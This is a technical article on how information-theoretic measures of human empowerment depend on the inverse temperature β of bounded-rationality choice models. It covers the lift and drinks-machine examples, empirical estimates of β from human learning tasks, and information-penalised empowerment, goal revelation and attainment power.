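# How estimates of human empowerment change with the assumed inverse temperature

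## Empowerment, limited decision makers and the inverse temperature

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. Three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire proposed it in 2005 as a general-purpose motive for artificial agents. Researchers who work on AI assistance have since used it to train an assistant to raise the empowerment of the person it serves, rather than its own. They find this attractive partly because nobody has to tell the assistant what the person wants.

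The standard calculation of empowerment assumes that a person can use every available option perfectly, but real people act out of habit, run out of time and press the wrong button. Models of bounded rationality (decision-making under limits of time, information or effort) describe this behaviour. One well-developed family of these models represents all the limits with a single number, the inverse temperature β. At β = 0 the modelled person acts on habit alone, and as β grows towards infinity their choices become perfect. Estimating how much influence a real person has requires both empowerment and a model of bounded rationality, so the estimate may depend on β.

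### Channels and their capacity

The mathematics of empowerment comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. In this theory, a channel consists of a set of inputs, a set of outputs, and the probability p(s|a) that output s follows input a. A telephone line is a channel, and so is anything else in which one thing affects another. For example, in a lift with four buttons that each lead to a different floor, the buttons are the inputs and the floors are the outputs.

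The entropy of the floor, H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s), is the average uncertainty about where the lift will stop. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of one fair coin toss. The mutual information between button and floor is the part of that uncertainty that disappears once one knows which button the passenger pressed:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S|A)

If the passenger presses all four buttons equally often, H(S) is 2 bits, since two yes-or-no questions single out one floor of four. The button determines the floor, so H(S|A) is zero and the mutual information is 2 bits. If the passenger lives on the third floor, and presses that button 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, the mutual information is only 1.36 bits in the same lift.

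Channel capacity does not depend on the passenger's routine. It is the largest mutual information that any pattern of button presses could produce, which is 2 bits for this lift. If two of the buttons led to the same floor, the capacity would be log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If the lift reached the right floor 85% of the time and each wrong one 5% of the time, the capacity would be 1.15 bits. A lift that stopped at random would have a capacity of zero, however many buttons it had.

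### Empowerment as a capacity

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, applied this to an agent acting in an environment. The input is a sequence of n actions, and the output is whatever the agent's own sensor registers n steps later. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

E = max I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ), with the maximum over all probability distributions p(aⁿ) on action sequences

They imagine an agent with free will that can perform any sequence of actions, and ask how much information it could "inject" into its future sensor readings. Work on assistance usually replaces the sensor with the state of the world, as *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) does. A person's empowerment is then the capacity, in bits, of the channel from their actions to future states.

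Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment* that when every action has one certain result, empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. Their standard example is a grid on which an agent can step in four directions or stay put. Five moves allow 3,125 sequences, but on an open grid these end on only 61 squares, so empowerment is log₂ 61, about 5.9 bits, and it is lower near walls. When results are uncertain, researchers use the iterative Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts with equal probabilities for all actions, measures how much each action's outcomes differ from the average outcomes, shifts probability towards the more distinctive actions, and repeats until the empowerment value settles.

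The original definition of empowerment fixes the whole action sequence in advance. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) let each action depend on what has happened so far, and treat the whole path of states as the outcome instead of just the last state. Their version never gives a lower value than the others, and all the versions give the same value for a single press of a lift button.

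The distribution that achieves the maximum in the definition is used only to calculate empowerment and does not describe how the agent behaves, although it is easy to mistake for the agent's policy. In the lift, it gives the four buttons equal probability, but no passenger presses buttons at random. Salge and colleagues stress that empowerment concerns only potential influence, and that the maximising distribution differs from the one that governs the agent's behaviour. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the maximiser "a device for scoring the state", not a model of what the person will do. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, add that it typically spreads its probability widely, while somebody pursuing a goal concentrates on the few actions that serve it.

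Heitzig and Potham (2026) object in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that empowerment takes no account of bounded rationality. An option adds to the capacity even if the person would hardly ever manage to pick it when they needed it. This is a separate objection from saying that empowerment predicts behaviour badly, which would not be a fair criticism. A defender can reply that empowerment is meant to measure potential, since a lift gives access to four floors even if the passenger is half asleep. That reply seems fair when the purpose is to compare lifts, but it is less convincing when an assistant decides which lift the passenger gets.

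### The free-energy model of a limited chooser

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, started from the effort it takes to decide. Their model treats a decision as a change from one set of choice probabilities to another. The person starts with a default policy p₀(a), the probabilities with which they would act if they spent no effort on deciding. Changing it into a new policy p(a) through deliberation takes effort.

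Ortega and Braun derive the cost of narrowing the possibilities down to some event from three conditions. The cost should depend only on the event's probability, add up over successive steps of narrowing, and be higher for less probable events. Only functions of the form −(1/β) log p meet these conditions. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) explain the same cost in terms of random search in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*. Someone who draws candidates at random until one lands in a target of probability p needs 1/p draws on average, and the cost is proportional to the logarithm of that number.

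For a whole policy, the cost becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new policy from the default, multiplied by 1/β. The divergence is

D(p‖p₀) = Σ p(a) log [p(a)/p₀(a)]

It is zero when the person simply follows the default, and it grows as they depart from it. If U(a) is the value of option a, the person in the model picks the policy with the largest free energy:

F(p) = Σ p(a) U(a) − (1/β) D(p‖p₀)

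The first term is the expected value of the choice and the second is what the deliberation costs. (Physicists would call F a negative free energy difference. The name comes from an analogy with heat engines, and so does "inverse temperature".)

The best policy follows in a few lines, which Bhandari (2026), in *Choice at Finite Capacity*, sets out for a consumer. Expected value is linear in p and the divergence is strictly convex, so for positive β the free energy is strictly concave and has exactly one maximum. Add a multiplier ν for the condition that the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to each p(a) to zero:

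U(a) − (1/β) [log(p(a)/p₀(a)) + 1] − ν = 0

Rearranging shows that log(p(a)/p₀(a)) equals βU(a) plus a constant that is the same for every option. Hence

p(a) = p₀(a) exp(βU(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ p₀(a) exp(βU(a))

This is the free-energy policy, which reweights the default by exp(β × value). At β = 0 every weight is 1, so the policy is the same as the default. As β grows, the best option's weight increases relative to the others, and in the limit the person picks it with certainty. Substituting the policy back into F gives (1/β) log Z, the value of the decision to the person minus the effort of making it. As β increases, this quantity rises from the average value under the default to the value of the best option.

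Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, derive the same policy by maximising expected value under a cap on the divergence. The multiplier that enforces the cap is 1/β, so a looser cap means a higher β. According to *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020), one can also view the divergence as a physical limit on the information that has to travel over a channel to whatever carries out the action. β concerns this channel, from what the person wants to what the person does, while empowerment concerns a later one, from the person's actions to the world.

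### A choice between two options

Suppose a commuter takes the bus four mornings out of five and the train on the fifth. Today the commuter has a job interview, and only the train will arrive in time. Arriving in time has value 1 and arriving late 0. The default probabilities are 0.8 for the bus and 0.2 for the train, so at inverse temperature β the chance of taking the train is 0.2e^β / (0.2e^β + 0.8).

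| β | Chance of taking the train | Departure from habit, in bits | Expected value minus cost | Chance of the train if the default were even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 0.20 | 50% |
| 1 | 40% | 0.16 | 0.30 | 73% |
| 3 | 83% | 1.34 | 0.52 | 95% |
| 7 | 99.6% | 2.28 | 0.77 | 99.9% |

The default matters a good deal at intermediate values of β. At β = 3, the habitual bus-taker misses the interview about one time in six, compared with about one time in twenty for a person with no habit either way. By β = 7, the difference has almost disappeared.

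The log-odds of train against bus are log(0.2/0.8) plus β times the difference in value. The first term reflects habit and equals −1.39, so if the train is better by one unit, the commuter takes it more often than the bus once β passes 1.39. A smaller difference requires a higher β. Two commuters who differ only in β can therefore favour different options. If the train were better by only 0.4, a commuter with β = 3 would still take the bus more often (the train's share is 45%), while one with β = 7 would take the train 80% of the time.

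Ortega and colleagues show that a crude search produces exactly the same probabilities, so a person can behave this way without calculating a divergence. Each route comes to mind with its default frequency. The commuter accepts the best route at once, accepts a worse one with probability exp(−β × shortfall in value), and otherwise waits for another to come to mind. At β = 3, the commuter accepts the bus only 5% of the times it comes up. The search takes about four draws on average at β = 3 and about five at β = 7.

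The search also helps with an old objection to models in which thinking takes effort. The objection is that deciding whether more thought is worth the effort also takes effort, and so on without end. Ortega and colleagues accept that no agent can fully reason about its own resources. On their account, the agent merely tries to get the best result and runs out of resources at some unforeseen point, which to an outside observer looks like a trade-off between value and effort. I think their account is weaker in what they call their central assumption, that all the different limits on deliberation can be captured by one parameter. Tiredness, a confusing display and lack of time may not all affect choice in the same way.

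The default matters too, because the letter β appears in models that treat habit differently. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making* (2021) notes that with an even default, the free-energy policy becomes the ordinary logit rule of economics, also known as softmax. In Heitzig and Potham's model, a person follows habit with a fixed probability and otherwise applies the logit rule. If the commuter followed habit one morning in five, the chance of catching the train could not exceed 84%, even at infinite β. Under the free-energy policy, that chance approaches 100% as β grows. A value of β therefore carries over from one model to the other only if the default in the free-energy policy is even and the fixed probability of following habit is zero, in which case both models reduce to the logit rule.

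### What a number for β means

An exponent has to be a pure number, so β must have units of one over value. Ortega and colleagues describe β as setting the exchange rate between information and utility. With natural logarithms in the policy, each bit of departure from the default reduces net value by 0.693/β units. At β = 3 that is 0.23 per bit, so the commuter's 1.34 bits reduce net value by 0.31, which is the gap in the table between an 83% chance of success and a net value of 0.52. At β = 7 the reduction is only 0.10 per bit.

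A statement such as "β is 3" therefore has no meaning until somebody fixes the scale of value. If the interview is scored from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1, the same commuter, with the same behaviour, has a β of 0.03. Adding a constant to every value has no such effect, because the constant cancels in Z. Behaviour cannot fix the scale either, since a person with β = 3 and options one unit apart chooses exactly as a person with β = 6 and options half a unit apart. Data on behaviour determine only the product of β and value, and the split between them is a convention.

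Heitzig and Potham treat a goal as an event that either happens or does not, and define the value of a situation as the probability that the event will happen. Value therefore runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the person attains the goal. Every β from here on refers to this scale, including the range from 3 to 7 that they suggest for people.

Under this convention, getting an interview and getting a snack both count as 1, although most people would think harder about the interview. β therefore has to account for that difference, and Heitzig and Potham allow it to vary with both the situation and the goal. Using a single β for each person simplifies their model further.

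### Why an assistant needs a value for β

Ellis and colleagues trained a coding assistant to empower programmers by writing the predictable parts of a program and stopping where the programmer has a real decision to make. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time. The definition of empowerment they started from has no parameter for how well the programmer chooses.

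*Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) models the user with the same divergence-penalised choice rule that Ortega and Braun use. In Heitzig and Potham's framework, the assistant forms no beliefs about what the person wants, but it needs assumptions about how the person acts for any given goal, including a value for the inverse temperature β. Its designers can set β by hand or estimate it from behaviour, but they cannot leave it out. Standard empowerment omits β from its objective, which amounts to scoring the person as a perfect chooser.

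An assistant can offer a person either two options or ten, each of which reliably achieves a different goal, and the person has no habit that favours any of them. Standard empowerment is 1 bit for the short menu and 3.3 bits for the long one, so an assistant that maximises it always offers ten. If the person chooses by the free-energy policy, and exactly one option on the menu meets their current goal, then at β = 7 they pick the right one 99.9% of the time from the short menu and 99% of the time from the long one. Adding eight goals barely reduces their accuracy. At β = 1 the figures are 73% and 23%, so the long menu covers five times as many goals but the person usually picks the wrong option from it.

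Which menu gives the person more influence at β = 1 depends on how one weighs many uncertain options against a few dependable ones. Researchers can penalise departures from habit (information-penalised empowerment), measure how much an observer learns about the person's goal from the outcome (goal revelation), or add up the chances of attaining each possible goal (attainment power). A rank reversal occurs when the preferred menu changes with β, and an assistant that assumes the wrong β can then offer the wrong menu. Heitzig and Potham find that the β they assume affects how many options their assistant offers and how often it asks for confirmation before carrying out a command.

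## Which inverse temperatures are plausible for people

Whether a reversal in the ranking of menus matters in practice depends on which values of β real people have. A reversal that occurs only at β = 0.1 matters little if nobody chooses that badly. Heitzig and Potham suggest a range of 3 to 7 in an appendix on possible extensions of their 2025 model. They assume that people typically err between 0.1% and 5% of the time and convert those two error rates into values of β, rather than fitting the range to data. Their 2026 paper, *A Fair Objective*, takes the model of human behaviour as an input, so whoever supplies that model chooses β.

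### From error rates to β

Suppose a person has two options, one of which certainly attains their goal while the other never does. If they have no habit either way, they pick the wrong one with probability

error = 1 / (1 + e^β)

When β is large, the error rate is close to e^(−β), so β is roughly −ln(error rate). An error rate of 5% gives β ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0, and 0.1% gives β ≈ −ln 0.001 ≈ 6.9. The approximation is accurate enough here, since the exact error rates at β = 3 and β = 7 are 4.7% and 0.09%.

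The number of options matters much more. If one option out of n is right and the rest are worthless, the formula becomes

error = (n − 1) / (e^β + n − 1)

| Options | Error at β = 3 | Error at β = 5 | Error at β = 7 | β for a 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7% | 0.7% | 0.09% | 2.9 |
| 3 | 9% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 3.6 |
| 10 | 31% | 6% | 0.8% | 5.1 |
| 20 | 49% | 11% | 1.7% | 5.9 |
| 100 | 83% | 40% | 8% | 7.5 |

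At β = 3, each wrong option is about a twentieth as likely as the right one, however many options there are, so with nineteen wrong options the chance of an error is almost a half. To keep the error rate the same with n options as with two, β has to rise by ln(n − 1). If people erred between 0.1% and 5% of the time with twenty options, β would range from 5.9 to 9.9. Because β and the error rate cannot both stay constant as the number of options changes, the reference range follows from the assumed error rates only for choices between two options.

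The conversion also assumes that the options differ by one unit of value. If the better option attains the goal 70% of the time and the worse one 30%, the difference is only 0.4, and the person picks the worse one 23% of the time at β = 3 and 6% of the time at β = 7. Habit can also raise the error rate, as it did for the commuter who usually takes the bus.

Differences in value can be tiny when a task has many small steps. Heitzig and Potham's simulations discount a goal by 1% for each step needed to reach it. Someone who takes one step in the wrong direction and then walks straight to the goal loses two steps, or about 0.02 units of value. A person choosing between the two directions by the logit rule with β = 7, and expecting to walk straight to the goal afterwards, would set off the wrong way 47% of the time. A range of β that describes careful choices between two buttons can therefore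 describe near-random behaviour when applied to every footstep.

Heitzig and Potham propose the range as a prior, so an assistant would average its predictions over many values of β instead of picking one. With twenty options and all values from 3 to 7 equally likely, the average error rate is 16%, compared with 11% at the midpoint of β = 5, because the low values contribute most of the errors.

### Estimates from human choices

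Psychologists usually estimate β from learning tasks. The participant repeatedly chooses between options with unknown chances of reward, and a model keeps a running estimate of each option's value to them. The softmax rule turns those estimates into choice probabilities, and the researchers fit the β that makes the participant's actual choices most probable. If a reward counts as 1 and no reward as 0, the estimated values lie between 0 and 1, and the fitted β is on the same scale as the reference range. For a task with other payoffs, converting the fitted β to that scale requires multiplying it by the difference between the best and worst outcomes.

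*The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* (Eckstein, Master and colleagues, 2022) reports on 291 people, aged 8 to 30, who each did three learning tasks in one session. In one task, they looked for gold coins in two boxes. The correct box held a coin 75% of the time and the other never did, and the boxes swapped roles without warning. In another, they learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred. The right flower earned a reward 70% of the time and the wrong one 30%.

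The researchers report the noise in people's choices as 1/β. It averaged 0.33 in the coin task and 0.095 in the butterfly task. With rewards coded as 1 and 0, these averages correspond to a β of about 3 for the coins and about 10.5 for the butterflies. The same people therefore sit at the bottom of the reference range in one task and well above it in the other. (The third task used a different noise parameter, which does not convert to β.)

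Neither figure transfers easily to a person choosing from an assistant's menu. In the coin task, the better box kept changing, so it made sense to try the other one now and then. The model treats those trials as noise, which lowers β, but a person who already knows what each option does has no reason to explore. The sample also included children, and noise fell with age before levelling off in early adulthood, so an estimate for adults alone would probably be above 3.

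The butterfly figure may be too high for this purpose. The model for that task has separate parameters for slow learning and for forgetting, which account for many of the mistakes, so β covers only the noise in choosing between values the person has already learned. If a participant valued the two flowers at their true reward rates, a β of 10.5 would mean choosing the worse one only 1.5% of the time. An assistant's designers would care about mistakes of every kind, and a β that covered them all would be lower.

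High values of β are hard to measure because the estimates depend on very rare mistakes. In a clear-cut choice between two options, β = 5 implies seven errors in a thousand trials and β = 7 implies one. Someone who always knows the right answer but presses the wrong key once in a hundred trials will appear to have a β of 4.6.

Researchers' own settings also affect the estimates. *Modeling flexible behavior in childhood to adulthood shows age-dependent learning mechanisms* reports that every fitted β was below 5, but the model did not allow values above 5. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, the researchers checked their fitting method on simulated choices with β from 1 to 36. A low estimate can reflect random choice, exploration, or a model that fails to capture what the person is doing, according to *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration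 in adolescents*.

For planning tasks, there is less evidence, and it is harder to convert to the scale of goal attainment. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues asked seven people to convey a known goal in a grid of coloured squares. Each person compared pairs of routes and also steered a route themselves, with controls that sometimes slipped. Their comparisons were close to optimal. When they steered, a robot learned their goals better with a fitted β than with the common default of 1. A route's value depends on the colours of the squares along it, so converting either β requires knowing how far apart the routes' total values are. With so few participants, the study is mainly useful as a warning that the same person with the same goal may need a different β for each interface.

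Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases and looked for the β that described each of them best. For short-sighted people, the best-fitting β was much the same whatever their goal. For people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes, it varied a good deal from goal to goal. A single number can therefore stand in for some human failings but not for others. (When the designers of a system cannot estimate β accurately, Ghosal and colleagues advise them to err on the low side.)

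Economists fit a similar parameter, called precision and usually written λ, to people's choices in games. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player applies a noisy choice rule, typically logit, and correctly anticipates how noisily the others will play. λ is measured per unit of payoff, so a value fitted to winnings in cents needs the same conversion as any other. It is also harder to use here because Heitzig and Potham explicitly do not assume that people hold correct beliefs about one another. If a player misjudges an opponent, the resulting choice may count as noise in an equilibrium model and lower the fitted λ, whereas in Heitzig and Potham's model it could be a good choice based on a wrong belief.

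### Differences between people and between tasks

People differ considerably even within one task. In the coin task, the standard deviation of 1/β was 0.15, so participants within one standard deviation of the average had β between about 2.1 and 5.6. In the butterfly task, the range was much narrower, about 9.6 to 11.6. The two ranges do not overlap, and Eckstein and colleagues found that noise, like every other parameter they compared, varied more between tasks than between people within a task.

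β depends partly on the person. Participants who chose more noisily in the butterfly task also tended to do so in the coin task, even after the researchers controlled for age. *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* likewise reports that people who chose more randomly in one condition of a task did so in its other conditions.

The connection is weak when the tasks differ more. In *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, Pike, Board and colleagues (2026) gave 548 people in the UK five online tasks, including choosing between doors with changing rewards, accepting or refusing gambles, and deciding whether a reward was worth some mental effort. They compared the parameters that act as an inverse temperature in each task. The strongest correlation between any two tasks was 0.23. It rose to 0.35 (95% interval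 0.26 to 0.43) when they estimated both tasks in a single model, which allows for measurement error. Even for this pair, a person's β in one task would account for only about an eighth of the variation in the other.

Unreliable measurement does not seem to be the main reason. Pike and colleagues had 115 of the participants repeat the tasks two weeks later. When they estimated the two sessions jointly, the correlation between sessions averaged 0.64 across all the parameters, not just the inverse temperatures. The parameters are therefore a fairly stable description of how a person does a particular task.

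Smaller changes to a task can also affect β. In *Humans adapt rationally*, people's β fell when the outcomes became noisier, but not when the underlying reward rates became more volatile. *Parameter Estimation in Softmax Decision-Making Models With Linear Objective Functions* (Reverdy and Leonard, 2016) found significant differences in fitted behaviour between closely related versions of a search task.

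An assistant that measures someone's β while they sort photographs learns little about their β when they choose a pension. The reference range is a reasonable guess for clear choices between two known options, but it is too narrow to cover people in general. Estimates from ordinary laboratory tasks run from about 2 to about 11, so a rank reversal at β = 2 or β = 10 may fall within the range of human behaviour.

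### A fixed β or a fixed budget in bits

β may vary so much because a person's information budget, rather than β, stays roughly constant across tasks. In Gottwald and Braun's derivation, this budget limits how far, in bits, the person's choices can depart from the default, and β is whatever value uses up the budget. Assuming a constant budget leads to different predictions than assuming a constant β when the task changes.

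A person with a fixed β puts more thought into choices that matter more, because they deliberate until another bit would add too little value to justify the effort. With a fixed budget, they would instead use the same number of bits whatever is at stake.

Take someone with β = 3 who faces two options one unit apart, either of which is equally likely to be the right one. They choose correctly 95% of the time and use 0.72 bits. Now let the difference in value shrink to 0.4:

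| Assumption | Chance of the better option | Bits used | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| β stays at 3 | 77% | 0.22 | 3 |
| Budget stays at 0.72 bits | 95% | 0.72 | 7.5 |

If a researcher fitted β to the second person, the estimate would jump from the bottom of the reference range to just above the top, although the person had not changed. The two assumptions also diverge as the number of options grows. With twenty options, one of them a full unit better than the rest, a person with a fixed β of 3 chooses correctly 51% of the time, and a person with a fixed budget of 0.72 bits does so 38% of the time.

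One can measure the bits from behaviour without fitting β. Policy complexity is the mutual information between the situation a person is in and the action they take. Somebody who presses the same key whatever they see has a policy complexity of zero. If each of three keys is right equally often, somebody who always presses the right one has a policy complexity of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. For this kind of choice, when rewards are certain, the reference range runs from 1.06 bits at β = 3 to 1.56 bits at β = 7, which is almost indistinguishable from perfect choice.

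Gershman and Lai (2021), in *The Reward-Complexity Trade-off in Schizophrenia*, measured policy complexity in 49 people diagnosed with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder and 36 healthy people. The participants had learned which of three buttons went with each picture, in blocks of two to six pictures. In both groups, average policy complexity was roughly constant across block sizes, as expected from a fixed budget. The patients had lower average policy complexity and a lower fitted β than the healthy participants.

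Yet when Gershman and Lai compared models of the same data, a model with a fixed β decisively beat one that adjusted β to stay within a fixed budget. They attributed this result to the design of the task. Extra pictures give people more to remember, but people still choose between the same three buttons for each picture. At the levels of complexity that people reached, the best β was almost the same for every block size, and the adjustable model's learned values differed by only about 0.04, so the experiment was a weak test of the difference between the two assumptions.

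Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, gave 200 people three tasks, each with three pictures and three keys. In the standard versions of the tasks, average policy complexity did not differ detectably between tasks, and people's complexity in one task correlated with their complexity in the others at 0.43 to 0.57. Both results make policy complexity look more stable than β, which differed threefold between two of Eckstein and colleagues' tasks and correlated at no more than 0.35 in Pike and colleagues' data.

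However, the comparison unfairly favors policy complexity because Lai and Gershman's tasks had nearly the same format, while the tasks in the other two studies differed in what people had to learn, remember and decide. A person with a fixed β would also show similar complexity across tasks with similar choices.

The amount of information people use to choose is not constant either. When Lai and Gershman cut the time limit for each choice from two seconds to one, both policy complexity and reward fell by about half a standard deviation. Complexity also fell slightly, but reward rose, in a version where one key was correct for every picture and some pictures had a second correct key. This suggests that people were not simply using as much information as a fixed limit allowed. The model that best matched the course of learning had both a limit on complexity and a level of reward that the person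 was content with, but the statistical comparison did not clearly distinguish it from the models with a fixed β.

As an exception to the preference for simple policies, Lai and Gershman mention some evidence that people seek out more complex policies in games without an explicit reward. They may do so because complex policies give them more control over what happens, which is directly relevant to empowerment. A budget measured while people work for points may therefore not apply when they are exploring what they can do.

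## What the estimates equal at zero and at infinite inverse temperature

The "empowerment" of a person who chooses imperfectly can mean at least three different quantities: information-penalised empowerment, goal revelation and attainment power.

In a reliable lift with four floors, all three estimates equal 2 bits for a passenger who always chooses perfectly (infinite inverse temperature) and might want to go to any floor. For a passenger who presses the buttons at random (zero inverse temperature), they equal 2, 0 and −2 bits respectively, the last with a reliability exponent of 2.

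An unreliable device can also make the estimates differ at infinite β. Suppose a drinks machine has two buttons. The tea button always delivers tea, while the coffee button delivers coffee 60% of the time and tea otherwise. The person using the machine is equally likely to want tea or coffee and has no habit that favours either button. Standard empowerment is only 0.407 bits, because a cup of tea is weak evidence of which button the person pressed.

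### Information-penalised empowerment

Information-penalised empowerment takes Ortega and Braun's free energy and puts action-outcome information in the place of expected value:

E(β) = max [I(A; S) − (1/β) D(p‖p₀)], with the maximum over all policies p

Both terms are in bits, so β has a different meaning in this formula. At β = 3, each bit of departure from the default cancels a third of a bit of influence. The reference range of 3 to 7 comes from chances of attaining a goal and may not suit this formula.

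As β falls towards zero, the penalty for any given departure from the default policy grows without limit, while the possible gain in information stays bounded. The best policy therefore approaches the default, and E(0) is the mutual information between action and outcome when the person follows habit. For the passenger who goes to the third floor 70% of the time, E(0) is 1.36 bits. For the passenger who presses buttons at random, E(0) is the full capacity of 2 bits, so the estimate does not depend on β.

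Other default policies can also reach the full capacity. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) restates the proof that, when every action has one certain result, choosing one action sequence for each reachable state and making those sequences equally likely is enough. On Salge and colleagues' open grid, where five moves can end on 61 squares, a policy that ends on every square equally often, with one fixed route to each, gives the full 5.93 bits. Moving at random, with each move equally likely to be a step in any of the four directions or a pause, still gives 5.07 bits.

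With only two actions and an even default policy, β hardly changes the estimate. *Universal A Posteriori Metrics Game* (Abbe and Pulikkoonattu, 2010) reports that using two inputs equally often achieves at least 94.2% of the capacity of any two-input channel. On the drinks machine, the estimate rises from 0.396 bits at β = 0 to 0.407 bits at infinite β. This small difference is a weakness if the aim is to measure how much a person loses from limited choice. Someone who presses buttons at random affects what comes out of the machine, but the effect has nothing to do with what they want to drink.

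As β goes to infinity, the penalty for diverging from the default policy goes to zero for every policy whose divergence is finite. The divergence is infinite if a policy uses an action that the default never uses, so the estimate approaches the capacity of the channel restricted to the default's actions. This limit equals standard empowerment if the default gives every action a nonzero probability. For the passenger with the 70% habit, the estimate falls short of 2 bits by at most 0.62/β bits.

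A passenger whose default never includes the fourth button has an estimate of at most 1.58 bits, even at infinite β. For someone who always presses the same button, the estimate is zero at every β. If one thinks of deliberation as a random search, as Ortega and colleagues do, the missing option never comes to mind, and searching for longer does not help. (A default policy can leave out an action without loss if it only duplicates another, such as a second button for the same floor.)

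The same condition applies when computing standard empowerment. Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, note that the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm converges from any starting policy that gives every action some probability. An action that starts with zero probability stays at zero through every update.

### Goal revelation

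Ruiz-Serra and colleagues treat the person's goal G as unknown to an observer, who starts with equal probabilities for N candidate goals and then watches the path of states ξ. Goal revelation is the average reduction in the observer's uncertainty:

I(G; ξ) = H(G) − H(G|ξ)

It cannot exceed log₂ N, however rich the environment is.

If habit does not depend on the goal, the free-energy policy at β = 0 is the same for every goal, so the outcome carries no information about the goal and revelation is zero. In the human model that Heitzig and Potham proposed in 2025, habit may depend on the goal. A person who wants tea might reach for the tea button without thinking, and the observer would then learn something about the goal even if deliberation contributed nothing.

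At infinite β, the person takes the best action for whichever goal they have. On the drinks machine, they press each button half the time, and revelation is 0.396 bits. This is slightly below the capacity of 0.407 bits, which they would reach by pressing the coffee button 41% of the time. The gap is wider when people want few of the things they could bring about. If a passenger only ever wants the first or the third floor, revelation in the reliable lift is at most 1 bit, while empowerment is still 2 bits.

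Ruiz-Serra and colleagues split the observer's remaining uncertainty into two parts, aliasing and ambiguity. Aliasing occurs when different goals lead to the same behaviour. If a hundred goals produce only two observable behaviours, revelation cannot exceed 1 bit. Ambiguity occurs when different behaviours lead to the same outcome, and it accounts for all the remaining uncertainty on the drinks machine. A higher β can reduce aliasing if it makes people act differently for different goals, but no β can remove the ambiguity caused by the coffee button.

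### Attainment power

Attainment power considers each possible goal in turn and asks how likely the person would be to attain it if they pursued it. With C(g) for that chance,

W = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, with the sum over all possible goals g

where ζ is the reliability exponent. When a goal takes several steps, C(g) also includes a discount for the delay.

In *A Fair Objective*, Heitzig and Potham derive most of this formula from axioms. Power should not depend on how the goals are labeled, should rise continuously with the chance of attaining each goal, and should stay the same when someone adds an unattainable goal. Comparisons between two situations should also ignore any goal that is equally attainable in both. Together these axioms lead to a sum over goals of some increasing function of C(g).

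Under a further axiom, a preference for reliability, power increases when some chance of success moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. If discounting all goals equally must also leave the ranking of situations unchanged, the function must raise C(g) to an exponent above 1. The logarithm follows from requiring power to add up across independent situations. The axioms allow several forms of C(g) itself, and Heitzig and Potham choose the discounted probability because it is the simplest.

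The reliability axiom is the most debatable. It favours shifting support from a person's worst-served goals to their best-served ones, and someone who values a broad range of opportunities may reject it. At ζ = 1, such a shift makes no difference, so a choice between two certain outcomes and a choice between two coin tosses with four different results both count as 1 bit. At ζ = 2, the choice between certain outcomes still counts as 1 bit, but the choice between coin tosses counts as zero.

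At β = 0, people attain goals only when habit happens to lead to them. If every outcome satisfies exactly one goal, the chances of attaining the goals sum to 1 whatever the habit is, so attainment power is zero at ζ = 1. For k equally likely outcomes, attainment power is (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which equals −log₂ k at ζ = 2.

Heitzig and Potham use this result to argue for ζ = 2. Attainment power is log₂ k when the person fully controls which of k outcomes occurs, and zero when the same outcome always occurs. When chance alone decides between the k outcomes, they want the value to be −log₂ k, the negative of its value under full control, and only ζ = 2 gives that. This symmetry argument does not show that people dislike uncertainty to that degree.

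The effect of habit at β = 0 is almost the opposite of its effect on information-penalised empowerment:

| Passenger in the reliable lift at β = 0 | Information-penalised empowerment | Attainment power at ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Presses buttons at random | 2 bits | −2 bits |
| Goes to the third floor 70% of the time | 1.36 bits | −0.94 bits |
| Always goes to the third floor | 0 bits | 0 bits |

These one-choice examples give negative values only because they leave out a condition of Heitzig and Potham's full framework, that the current state always satisfies at least one possible goal. This condition adds 1 to the sum and keeps attainment power from falling below zero.

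At infinite β, C(g) becomes the best chance of reaching g that any action offers. In the reliable lift, attainment power is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, for every ζ. On the drinks machine, the best chances are 1 for tea and 0.6 for coffee, so attainment power is 0.678 bits at ζ = 1 and 0.444 bits at ζ = 2. Both figures are higher than standard empowerment.

### A chain of bounds

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect attainment, revelation and capacity in one chain of inequalities:

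attainment floor ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised directed information ≤ standard empowerment

Directed information measures how much an observer can learn about each new state from a person's actions so far, beyond what the earlier states already show. Mutual information would be misleading here because it also counts people's reactions to what they see. If somebody raises a hand whenever a traffic light turns red, their actions carry information about the light but don't change it. *The Capacity of Channels with Feedback* shows that directed information never exceeds mutual information, and that the two are equal only when there is no feedback. They are therefore equal for a single choice.

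The right-hand inequality holds because empowerment is defined as a maximum over policies, and the person's actual behaviour, averaged over their possible goals, is one of those policies.

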